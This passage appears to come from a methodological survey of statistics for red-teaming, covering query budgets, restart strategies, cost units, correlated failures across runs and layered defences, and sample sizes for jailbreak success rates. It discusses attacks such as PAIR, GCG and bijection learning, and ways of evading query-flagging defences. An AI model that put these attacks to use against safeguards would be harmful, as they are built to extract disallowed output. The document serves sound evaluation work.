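Including the failures reverses the ranking. The baseline's median changes even more, from 21 queries to 10,000, because more than half of its runs failed.

The same problem affects another of their comparisons, against a classifier that compresses and reconstructs each image before labelling it. Square Attack, a random search, averaged 57 queries over its successes, while SignHunter, which estimates a useful direction in which to change the image, averaged 208. But Square Attack succeeded on only 36.1% of the images, compared with 87.6% for SignHunter. If each failure were counted as 10,000 queries, the averages would be about 6,400 for Square Attack and 1,400 for SignHunter.

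If each failed run is counted as using the full budget of Q queries, the average estimates E[min(T,Q)], the expected number of queries that a run uses before it succeeds or reaches the limit. This quantity is meaningful, but it depends on Q. In a harder test by Ma and colleagues, SWITCH succeeded on 74.7% of images with an average of 3,457 queries, and the extended version succeeded on 83% with 4,593. If the budget had been 50,000 and no further run had succeeded, the averages would have been about 13,600 and 11,400, and the extended version would have appeared to need fewer queries. A reader therefore needs the success rate and the budget next to the average.

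If runs stop at different points, for example because some of them crash, the *Kaplan–Meier estimator* can combine them. At each query count s, it divides the number of runs that succeed at s by the number still active just before s. It then subtracts each fraction from one and multiplies the results for all s up to t to estimate P(T > t). The method assumes that a run's stopping point is unrelated to its chance of success. Account suspensions would violate this assumption, since hard requests draw more refusals and may get an account suspended sooner.

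### Stable averages over very different images

An average query count can be highly reproducible even when few individual counts are close to it. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks on image classifiers. To check whether their results depended on the choice of images, they drew five random sets of 1,000 photographs, one from each of 1,000 categories. Success rates and average query counts varied little between the sets, and the ranking of the attacks stayed consistent.

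However, individual images varied greatly, and on some of them every attack either failed or needed very many queries. The averages can still be stable because averaging over 1,000 images reduces random variation by a factor of √1000, or about 32. If query counts for single images had a standard deviation of 3,000, the standard deviation of the average would be only about 95, so stable averages are not evidence that the images are similar.

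Zheng and colleagues suggest that the hard images lie far from the classifier's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. Their main evidence is plots of the regions around easy and hard images. The explanation is plausible, but measuring each image's distance to the boundary would test it better than visual inspection does.

### Curves of success against queries

Plotting the share of cases broken within t queries, for every t up to the budget, avoids choosing one summary:

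- The height at the budget is the usual success rate.
- The point where the curve reaches 50% is the median, with failures included.
- The area above the curve, up to Q, is the average with failures at Q.

The last of these follows from a general identity. A run uses its first query for certain, its second only if the first failed, and so on, which gives:

E[min(T,Q)] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > Q−1)

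Each term is the share of cases still unbroken, or the gap between the curve and 100%.

Curves also show when one attack overtakes another. The success rate of SimBA's smooth version rises faster at first than that of the pixel version but ends lower. In the harder tests by Ma and colleagues, SWITCH had the highest success rate below 1,000 queries, but its rate could level off below that of its extended version.

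Recent work on images reports more of this information. *STROKE* (2026) gives success rates at 5,000 and 10,000 queries and counts failed attacks at the query limit when averaging query counts. Its supplement gives medians and figures for successful attacks only. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on a method for choosing queries efficiently, reports queries to first success and success under a fixed budget, and includes a curve showing how quickly successes accumulate.

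For language models, He et al. publish curves up to 100 target calls per request and an average that counts each failure as 100 calls. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, PAIR succeeded on 30.5% of requests and averaged 78.8 calls, while Best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% and averaged 60.9. Counting only successes, the averages would be about 30 calls for PAIR and 45 for Best-of-N, which would favour PAIR even though it failed on more than two-thirds of requests.

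He and colleagues stop each run at the first answer that the judge labels a success. A false success therefore raises the success rate and reduces T, which makes an attack look stronger and more efficient than it is.

### Success, queries and the size of the change

An image attack also has to keep its changes small, or the altered picture may no longer resemble the original. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an attack by two limits, a query budget and a perturbation budget, which caps the size of the change. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker can artificially lower the query count by accepting more failures or larger changes, so the query count, success rate and perturbation size have to be reported together.

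SimBA shows how queries and size are linked. Each step changes the image by an amount ε in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the steps add up, so after n steps:

size of the total change ≤ √n × ε

Larger steps can produce a wrong label in fewer queries but usually change the input more. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same limit on the total change.

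Some attacks that see only the winning label start with a heavily altered image that the classifier already mislabels, then shrink the alteration. Their success rate is 100% from the first query, which is meaningless until the tester sets a maximum size for the alteration. When Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with one such attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service, they counted the other attack's result as a success only if its alteration was no larger than the largest in a successful SimBA run. On 50 images with 5,000 queries each, SimBA succeeded on about 70% and the other attack on 25%. They compared SimBA with only one attack because the service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and others could have cost up to $150 per image.

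The ranking of defences can also depend on the chosen limit on perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robustness over a range of perturbation sizes, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. In some pairs of defences, the one that is more robust at the usual reference size is less robust at larger sizes.

Tests on language models usually lack this third quantity, because most attacks on them don't limit how far the prompt may depart from the original request. The closest substitute is perhaps the usefulness of the answer. A tester can raise the success rate or lower the query count by accepting vaguer answers, much as an image attack can by making larger changes to the image. He and colleagues therefore score the harmfulness of the answers separately.

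### When restarting saves queries

If a run has gone 1,000 queries without success, the attacker can continue it or start a fresh one. Suppose that the attacker restarts after every t unsuccessful queries, and that the runs on this test case are independent. Let C be the expected total number of queries. The first run uses E[min(T,t)] queries on average. With probability 1 − P(T≤t) it fails, and the attacker is back at the beginning with an expected C still to go:

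C = E[min(T,t)] + [1 − P(T≤t)] × C

Solving for C gives:

C = E[min(T,t)] / P(T≤t)

Now take a test case on which half of all runs succeed at exactly query 100 and the other half stall for ever. With a restart after 100 queries, every run costs 100 and half of them succeed, so C = 100/0.5 = 200. Waiting longer only wastes queries on stalled runs:

| Restart after | Expected queries to success |
|---|---|
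| Fewer than 100 queries | Never succeeds |
| 100 queries | 200 |
| 1,000 queries | 1,100 |
| 10,000 queries | 10,100 |
| No restart | Infinite, because half of the runs never succeed |

A tester who allowed one run of 10,000 queries would report a success rate of 50%. Splitting the same 10,000 queries into 100 short runs would almost certainly produce at least one successful attack on the case.

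Restarting saves queries only when a long run without success on a case suggests that the search has stalled. If T is geometric, E[min(T,t)] equals P(T≤t)/p, so C is 1/p for every t and restarting makes no difference. If a search makes steady progress, restarting loses that progress.

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1990s with randomised search programs. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the distribution of T is known, the best strategy is to restart after a suitably chosen fixed t. For an unknown distribution, they gave a schedule of mostly short and occasionally long runs whose expected running time exceeds that of the best strategy by at most a logarithmic factor. Gomes, Selman and colleagues found that some search programs had very long-tailed running times on a single problem, and that restarts removed much of the tail.

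The calculation changes if the cases differ rather than the runs. Suppose that half of the test cases always break at query 100 and the other half are unbreakable. Restarting doesn't help, because the attack breaks the first half without a restart and fails on the second half every time. Only repeated runs on the same cases can distinguish this situation from the previous one, as with the two causes of a two-peaked histogram.

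Putting pooled data from all cases into the formula gives 200 queries in this example too. This is the number of queries per broken case for an attacker who has no preference between cases and moves to a new one after 100 queries, not the number needed to break a given case, which is either 100 or infinite. An attacker with no preference between cases benefits from giving up early. In set C, abandoning each case after one query takes 3.3 queries per broken case, while persisting for up to 100 takes about 23.

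Zheng and colleagues use a similar ratio, average queries divided by success rate, to compare how hard different classifiers are to attack. It equals the pooled formula only if the average counts failed attacks at the query limit. For the SWITCH baseline in the table above, the ratio with failures included is 6,077/0.398, or about 15,300 queries per broken image. Using the average over successes alone would give 382, which looks better than the extended version's 555.

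### Which unit of cost

He and colleagues argue for target calls as the main unit. Every black-box attack has to query the target, a tester can count the calls exactly, and providers limit them. Their rules count refusals, blocked responses and warm-up queries, and count each answer separately when one request returns several. Such rules matter because, as *Dashed Line Defense* notes, one new candidate image may take several queries to produce, so an attack can have far fewer iterations than queries.

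Counts of target calls omit the attacker's own work, however. He and colleagues record calls to the attacker's helper model separately. The tree-search attack TAP, limited to 20 target calls per request, averaged about 50 helper calls per request across five targets. In a separate comparison of attacks that use a helper model, no attack used the fewest calls of both kinds at every success level. The choice of attack therefore depends on which kind of call is more limited.

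In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead total the computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters takes roughly 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens. They plot the success rate against the average computation per request, including failed runs, and read off the computation needed to reach 50% success. On one model without safety training, three attacks reached 100% success within ten steps, but reaching 50% took 59.3 trillion operations for GCG, which uses the model's gradients, compared with 11.2 trillion for PAIR and 9.2 trillion for a set of fixed templates.

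The absolute compute totals are doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict. By the paper's formula, each verdict therefore takes 32 trillion operations, which is more than some of the totals reported for whole attacks. Adding that amount for each verdict would also narrow the relative gap between attacks that use little compute and those that use a lot.

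Measuring attacks in FLOPs can also make a large model look more robust merely because it takes more computation to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and running the target takes nearly all the computation in a GCG step. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra computation in each step, not from additional steps. For closed models, nobody outside the company knows the number of operations per answer, so He and colleagues consider FLOPs unsuitable as the only unit for black-box attacks.

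The choice of unit can even reverse the advice to an attacker. Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as a division of a fixed budget B between improving a prompt and sampling answers to it:

(optimisation steps × cost per step) + (answers × cost per answer) ≤ B

One GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about as many FLOPs as sampling 90 answers. After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 37% of requests with one sampled answer per request. After five steps, it succeeded on 46% with 50 answers per request, using a few per cent of the computation. Published success rates for different attacks are based on anywhere from one to 10,000 answers per request, so more sampling may explain part of what looks like better optimisation.

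If the target is a hosted model and target calls are the scarce resource, the comparison looks different. An attacker can run GCG on an open model at home and send only the finished prompt to the target. The 250 steps then use no target calls at all, while each of the 50 answers uses one. Sampling is cheap in FLOPs and expensive in calls. (The success rates themselves would also change, because a prompt developed on one model often works less well on another.)

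Token counts are closer than call counts to what a customer pays for, because calls can differ greatly in length. A refusal may take one sentence and a full answer several pages. In a conversation, the software normally resends the whole earlier exchange at each turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 portions over ten turns, compared with ten for ten separate requests. Discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out token use, prices and the time people spend writing templates.

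All of these units count queries of the same length equally, but a query flagged as suspicious may get the attacker blocked or their account suspended. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found that existing attacks on image classifiers made many queries that a security system would flag. They designed attacks with 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of these needed far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

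*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives flagged and ordinary queries different weights and minimises the weighted total. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, and another needs 3,000 queries, 100 of them flagged. If a flagged query counts r times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted totals are 500 + 500r and 2,900 + 100r, so the second attack has the lower total whenever r is above 6. Testers seldom know r, but they can publish the number of flagged or refused queries alongside the total so that readers can apply their own weight.

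## Joint distributions: whether different runs, settings and defences fail on the same test cases

An attack with a 30% success rate may succeed on the same test cases in every run or on different ones each time. The *joint distribution* of outcomes, meaning how often each combination of success and failure occurs on the same case, distinguishes these possibilities. It also determines how much an attacker gains from a second attack and how much a developer gains from a second defence.

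### Two runs of one attack

Suppose a tester runs an attack twice on every test case, with fresh randomness each time, and gets these results:

| | Run 2 succeeds | Run 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 succeeds | 22% | 8% | 30% |
| Run 1 fails | 8% | 62% | 70% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

If success in one run were unrelated to success in the other, both would succeed on 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and at least one on 51%. Here both succeed on 22% and at least one on 38%. The correlation φ measures the overlap. With success rates μ₁ and μ₂, it is:

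φ = (share broken by both − μ₁μ₂) / √[μ₁(1−μ₁) × μ₂(1−μ₂)]

For the table, this gives (0.22 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.62.

φ is closely related to the case histogram. If the two runs are independent once the case is fixed, both succeed on case i with probability p_i². The average of p² over the cases equals μ² plus the variance of p, so the numerator of φ is the variance of p and the denominator is μ(1−μ). Their ratio is the intra-case correlation ρ. Two runs per case are therefore enough to estimate how unequal the cases are, although they say little about any single case.

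They also do not determine the shape of the histogram. The share of cases on which three runs all succeed estimates the average of p³, the share on which four runs all succeed estimates the average of p⁴, and so on.

### Independent work with shared difficulties

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the outputs by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on the same input is the average of θ², which exceeds the probability expected under independence by the variance of θ. The programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. Programs can fail together even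 if the teams never communicate or share code, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

AI-written programs show the effect too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 programs, written with various combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. Groups that failed on the same inputs included programs written by different agents and in different languages.

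For two different attacks with per-case success rates a and b, the same calculation gives:

share broken by both = μ_a μ_b + covariance of a and b

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that the covariance between two attacks' success rates cannot be negative if a single difficulty drives both rates in the same direction. But it can be negative if each attack works best where the other is weakest. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and showed that such diversity reduces simultaneous failures. A negative covariance means that two attacks together break more cases than they would if their successes were independent.

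### Best, mean and union over settings

Many attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the instructions for a helper model, and papers often report only the best combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that this leaves out how typical the best result is and how many further prompts the other settings would break. They propose two measures:

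- The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR, with the mean taken over all tested settings. It is 0 if every setting does equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works.
- *Union Coverage* is the share of prompts that at least one tested setting breaks.

Considering VSM can change which attack looks stronger. An attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean ASR of 16%, while one with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. The first attack is stronger if the attacker knows the best setting, but the second is stronger if the attacker picks a setting at random.

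Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench prompts, with one automated judge. They ran PAIR in nine settings, combining three sets of instructions for its helper model with one, two or three rounds of revision. The other attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target an encoding and then sends the request in that encoding. They tried six values for each of two bijection learning parameters and generated one answer per prompt under each of the 36 combinations.

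| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Of the 100 prompts, the best setting missed 18 to 33 that another setting broke. On Mistral, bijection learning's best result was about five times its mean, and every prompt broke under at least one setting. The set of prompts broken by at least one setting is more informative than the best single score for deciding which requests a model handles safely.

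However, both measures depend on which settings the tester includes. The nine PAIR settings include short runs that nobody would expect to match the longest ones. Counting only the three-round settings lowers the VSM on Mistral from 0.43 to 0.14 but leaves the union at 88%. For bijection learning on Qwen3, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Leaving them out triples the mean to 21% and lowers the VSM to 0.59, again without changing the union. A tester can therefore make an attack look more or less sensitive by adding or removing settings that hardly work.

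The bijection attack has two parameters, the number of letters the encoding leaves unchanged and the number of teaching examples. On all three targets, the best setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so by the paper's own definition the request is not encoded at all. On Mistral, the six settings of this kind differ only in the number of teaching examples, and together they break 95% of the prompts. Most of the union may therefore come from making nearly the same request six times rather than from varying the encoding.

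### Variety or repetition

A union grows with the number of tries even if the settings are equivalent. If every case has p = 10% under each of 36 equivalent settings, the mean ASR is 10% and the expected union is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues show formally that if all the prompt variants in a set are identical, "at least one variant succeeds" means "at least one of K samples succeeds".

The best score also grows, but more slowly. Suppose that 36 equivalent settings each have a true success rate of 50% on 100 equally hard cases. Chance alone will push the highest of the 36 observed rates to around 60%, which gives a VSM of about 0.17 even though the true value is zero. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the best setting with one set of runs and measuring its success rate with another.

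Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between union and best as a sign that the settings are complementary, meaning that they break different prompts. Their per-setting results for PAIR allow a partial check. The last column below shows the union that would result if success with one set of instructions were unrelated to success with the others:

| Target and rounds | Best of three | Union of three | Union if unrelated |
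|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one round | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B, two rounds | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, three rounds | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, one round | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, two rounds | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, three rounds | 75% | 93% | 96% |

In all six rows, the union is slightly smaller than it would be if the sets of instructions succeeded independently. The sets broke different prompts, but chance alone could produce such differences. On Mistral with one round, repeating the best instructions three times could have broken anywhere from 24% of the prompts, if the same ones broke every time, to 56%, if all were equally hard. The three different sets together broke 48%, which is within that range, so the data cannot show whether varying the instructions helped.

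The missing control is to run one setting as many times as there are settings, with fresh randomness each time, and compare the test cases on which the attack succeeds at least once in those runs with those on which it succeeds under at least one setting. Chouldechova and colleagues included this control when they reran Generation Exploitation, and they attributed the high success rates to very random sampling combined with many attempts, not to the settings themselves.

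With two settings, the benefit of variety has an exact form. Let a and b again be the success rates of the two settings on a case. One run of each breaks at least one more often than two runs of the same setting, averaged over the two settings, by:

½ × average of (a − b)²

The difference is never negative, and it is zero only if the two settings have the same success rate on every case. If two settings each always break 30 of 100 cases, with no case in common, repeating either one breaks 30 cases and using both breaks 60. Estimating the difference takes two runs of each setting. Because the formula compares using both settings with the average of the two repeats, a tester also has to compare it with repeating the better setting, which may still break more cases if the other one is weak.

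### Pairs of defences

Developers often put several safeguards around a model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. For two defences that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that passes both is:

p₁p₂ + φ × √[p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂)]

If two defences each let through 30% of attack prompts, and the correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.62, then 22% of the prompts get past both. Multiplying the two rates would give 9%, because it assumes that the defences fail independently.

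Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers can mean three different things when they ask whether two defences fail together. They measured all three on seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, using 100 harmful requests:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability to requests | Attack each defence separately and compare which requests get through | φ from 0.01 to 0.65 |
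| Shared failure on prompts | Send the same finished prompts to both defences | φ from 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Success against the whole stack | Attack all the defences together | 2% for seven defences, 57% for six |

These quantities can differ widely. Two defences may both fail on the same request but on different prompts, each of which the other defence would have blocked. The formula above applies only when both defences face the same prompts, so it cannot be used with a φ calculated from separate attacks.

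As a baseline for interpreting the results of the separate attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model three times and calculated φ for each pair of runs. The values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564 (mean 0.62), even though there was no defence to cause shared failures. When they had the same responses judged twice, φ was 0.926, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack, not the judge.

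Seven defences make 21 pairs. In the 15 pairs without the strongest defence, a safety classifier, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The baseline, φ between two runs of the attack without any defence, was 0.62. Only five pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, and the 95% interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide. No pair was measurably above the baseline, so these values are not strong evidence that the defences share weaknesses.

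The six pairs with the classifier had much lower φ values, from 0.01 to 0.11, mostly because the attack succeeded on 3% of requests through the classifier and about 74% through most of the other defences. With rates that far apart, φ cannot exceed about 0.10 even if every request that passes the classifier also passes the other defence, so the low values are not evidence that the classifier has different weak points.

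Differences between requests explained much of the remaining association. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model, the average φ in the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The 0.171 may still partly reflect difficulty, since three runs measure a request's difficulty only roughly.

Five of the seven defences had almost no effect on this attack, with success rates of 72% to 75% compared with 74% for the unprotected model. Comparing two such defences amounts to comparing two runs on the unprotected model, so a φ near the baseline is expected. It does not show that layered defences generally share no weaknesses beyond the difficulty of the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where defences sometimes fail, which makes it least useful for the strongest ones.

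The baseline varied widely on their second target, Llama 2 7B, where the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. The three pairs of runs gave baseline values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the baseline was 0.504 and no pair of defences exceeded it. The third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs of defences then exceeded it. One pair of runs is therefore not enough to estimate the baseline when successes are rare.

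### Why separate tests can underestimate a stack's failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed also used the results of attacking each defence separately to forecast how many requests would get through a stack, then compared the forecast with the actual result. Without the classifier, 47% of requests got through all six defences in separate attacks, but 57% got through the six combined. The forecasts for four pairs of defences were also too low, by 7 to 9 percentage points. They attribute the gaps to interactions between the defences.

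Randomness in the attack could produce gaps of this size without any interaction. The forecast counts a request as vulnerable only if several separate runs all succeed, while the attack on the stack needs only one successful run. On the unprotected model, one run succeeds on 74% of requests. With φ = 0.62, two runs both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67%. That is a gap of 7 points with no defences present, and it would be larger for six runs. Interactions may widen the gap, but to measure their contribution a tester would have to compare it with the gap from the same number of runs on the unprotected model.

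The advice to attack the assembled stack is sound either way, because developers want to know what gets through the deployed system and only that test measures it directly.

### The worst-case objection

A sceptic might say that security needs none of this, because an attacker will use whatever works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, supports this view with an example of how average performance can be a poor guide to security. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may succeed.

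For image classifiers, they recommend a worst-case score. Let f(a, x) be 1 if the classifier still labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. The score is:

average over images x of [minimum over attacks a of f(a, x)]

The worst-case score counts an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Computing the average accuracy under each attack and then taking the minimum gives only the accuracy under the strongest single attack, which can miss images that other attacks break, as in Goodfellow's example. One minus the worst-case score is the fraction of images that at least one attack breaks, or the union over attacks. Union Coverage applies the same rule to the settings of one attack on a language model.

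The rule counts every case that any attack broke, and it prevents an inconclusive result in which one defence does better against attack X and the other against attack Y. Carlini and colleagues concede that the best single attack often comes very close to the worst case in practice. Still, AutoAttack, a widely used test for image classifiers, combines four different attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that some attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, and that attacks with similar average success rates may succeed on different images.

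The worst-case rule discards how often each case broke and which attack broke it, so a case that broke in one of 36 trials counts the same as one that broke in all 36. This matters little if attacks and targets behave the same way every time. Adding a nearly identical attack then changes almost nothing, which is why Carlini and colleagues consider it a waste of effort. But if the target samples its answers, a nearly identical attack gives it another chance to fail, and the worst-case score keeps falling as the tester adds more. Attempts that the judge wrongly marks as successful accumulate in the same way.

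The discarded counts also help to estimate the worst case, because they indicate whether the union has stopped growing. If each trial breaks a case with probability p, the chance of exactly one success in n trials is n × p × (1−p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the chance that the first n−1 trials fail and the last one succeeds. The number of cases with exactly one success, divided by n, therefore estimates how many new cases the last round of trials was expected to break. The next round should break slightly fewer. If 18 cases have exactly one success in 36 trials, another trial on every case would break about half a new case on average. If no case has exactly one success, the union has probably levelled off for this attack.

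Maple and colleagues answer the objection differently. They agree that the best ASR measures the strongest single setting, but add that an attacker can switch settings from one prompt to the next. Someone who cares only about the worst case should therefore ask for the union across settings and the number of trials used to compute it.

### The cost of reporting joint results

Maple and colleagues ask testers to report the settings they tried, not to try every combination, which would be impractical for many attacks. Researchers who publish a best score have usually run several settings to find it, so the extra work is mainly in the analysis. Maple and colleagues also argue that readers can't work out the union from published comparisons of settings. For example, from PAIR's three success rates on Mistral with one round (19%, 17% and 24%), a reader can deduce only that the union lies between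 24% and 60%.

Their reply works for reporting, but not for the repeated runs needed to separate the effect of varying the settings from the effect of repeating an attack. In the bijection study, testing 36 settings on 100 prompts took 3,600 answers per target. Repeating the best setting 36 times would take up to 3,600 more. Running every setting a second time would take the same number and would also let researchers calculate φ within and between settings. Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because of the expense, so cost already limits which systems get this kind of test.

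Baselines can take much less computation when each run is short. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their study with an attack that evaluated a median of 24 candidate prompts per request instead of 720. The baseline φ was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the classifier exceeded it, by 0.030, so the shorter attack led to the same conclusion about these pairs with about a thirtieth of the search effort. It was not a substitute for the longer attack in other respects, though, because it succeeded on 19% of requests through the safety classifier, compared with 3% for the longer attack.

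## How many test cases and trials are needed

A tester with time for 10,000 trials can run one trial on each of 10,000 test cases, 100 trials on each of 100 cases, or something in between. Adding cases usually improves the estimate of the mean ASR more than adding repeats does. The case histogram and ASR@k need repeats as well, because both depend on success rates within single cases.

### The variance of the mean ASR

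Suppose a tester draws K test cases at random from a large population of similar ones and runs n independent trials on each. The observed success rate on one case can miss the population mean for two reasons. The case may be easier or harder than average, which contributes Var(p), the variance of the per-case success rate. The n trials also measure that case's p only roughly, which contributes p(1−p)/n, or E(p(1−p))/n on average over the cases. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over K cases divides the total by K:

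variance of the estimated mean ASR = [Var(p) + E(p(1−p))/n] / K

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for ordinary tests of language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. Extra trials reduce only the prediction variance, while extra cases reduce both.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. In set A, where all 100 cases have p = 0.30, Var(p) is zero and E(p(1−p)) is 0.21. The standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points with one trial per case to 1.4 with ten. In set C, which has 30 easy and 70 hard cases, Var(p) is 0.170 and E(p(1−p)) is only 0.040. The standard error is also 4.6 points with one trial per case, but it falls only to 4.2 with ten, and further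 trials cannot bring it below 4.1.

Unlimited repeats can shrink the standard error only to √ρ times its one-trial value, where ρ is the intra-case correlation. In C, that is 90% of the one-trial value. The fits by Feng and colleagues imply that repeats can reduce the standard error by at most 21% for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, which has a two-peaked histogram. The maximum reduction is about 75% for altered letters on Llama 3.1 8B, where nearly all requests are hard.

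Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs can narrow the intervals for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow them by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so repeats could help more in attack tests at higher temperatures.

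### New cases or the same cases

The formula changes if the benchmark is the whole population of interest, for example a complete list of the actions an AI agent must never take. There is then no luck in the choice of cases, so Var(p) drops out:

variance for a fixed set of cases = E(p(1−p)) / (nK)

For set C, this gives a standard error of 2.0 points with one trial per case and 0.6 with ten. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the same distinction for accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar ones.

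A common mistake is to pool all trials as if they were independent. For 100 cases with ten trials each, pooling gives a standard error of 1.4 points for both A and C. That is correct for A, but for C it is about a third of the right value for new cases and more than twice the right value for the same cases. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models in their ranking.

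The cases counted in K also have to be independent. If a benchmark contains ten rewordings of each of ten harmful goals, its effective size may be closer to ten than to 100. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Neither formula accounts for bias in how the cases were selected. People usually write or choose harmful requests by hand, so a benchmark is rarely a random sample of what attackers ask for.

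### Detecting a difference between two systems

Two systems tested on the same cases share much of the luck in the choice of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires about this many cases:

K = 7.85 × [variance of the per-case difference in p + (E₁ + E₂)/n] / δ²

E₁ and E₂ are the two systems' values of E(p(1−p)). Suppose both systems have variances like those in C, and their per-case success rates correlate at 0.5. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points then takes about 196 cases with one trial each, or 140 with ten each. If all cases were equally hard, as in A, it would take about 330 cases with one trial each, or 33 with ten each.

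In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727.

### Estimating ASR@k

The group-counting method from *τ-bench* can be written as a formula. If C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, a case with c successes in n trials has the estimate:

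1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. Each group has probability (1−p)^k of containing only failures, so averaging the formula over the cases gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@k.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the formula works only for k up to n. No unbiased formula exists for larger k, because the expected value of any estimate based on n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1−p)^k has degree k. Every forecast beyond n therefore needs an assumption about the histogram, as SABER's does.

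At k = n, the estimate for a case is 100% if any trial succeeded and 0% otherwise. One success in 100 trials gives an estimate of 10% for k = 10, but 100% for k = 100. The k = 100 estimate depends heavily on luck, since a case with p = 1% has a 37% chance of no success in 100 trials.

Repeated trials therefore matter more for ASR@k than for the mean. In set C, going from ten trials per case to 100 lowers the standard error of the mean ASR for new cases from 4.2 points to only 4.1. The same increase lowers the standard error of ASR@10 from 5.0 points to 3.6 for new cases, and from 3.7 to 1.1 if the 100 cases are the whole population.

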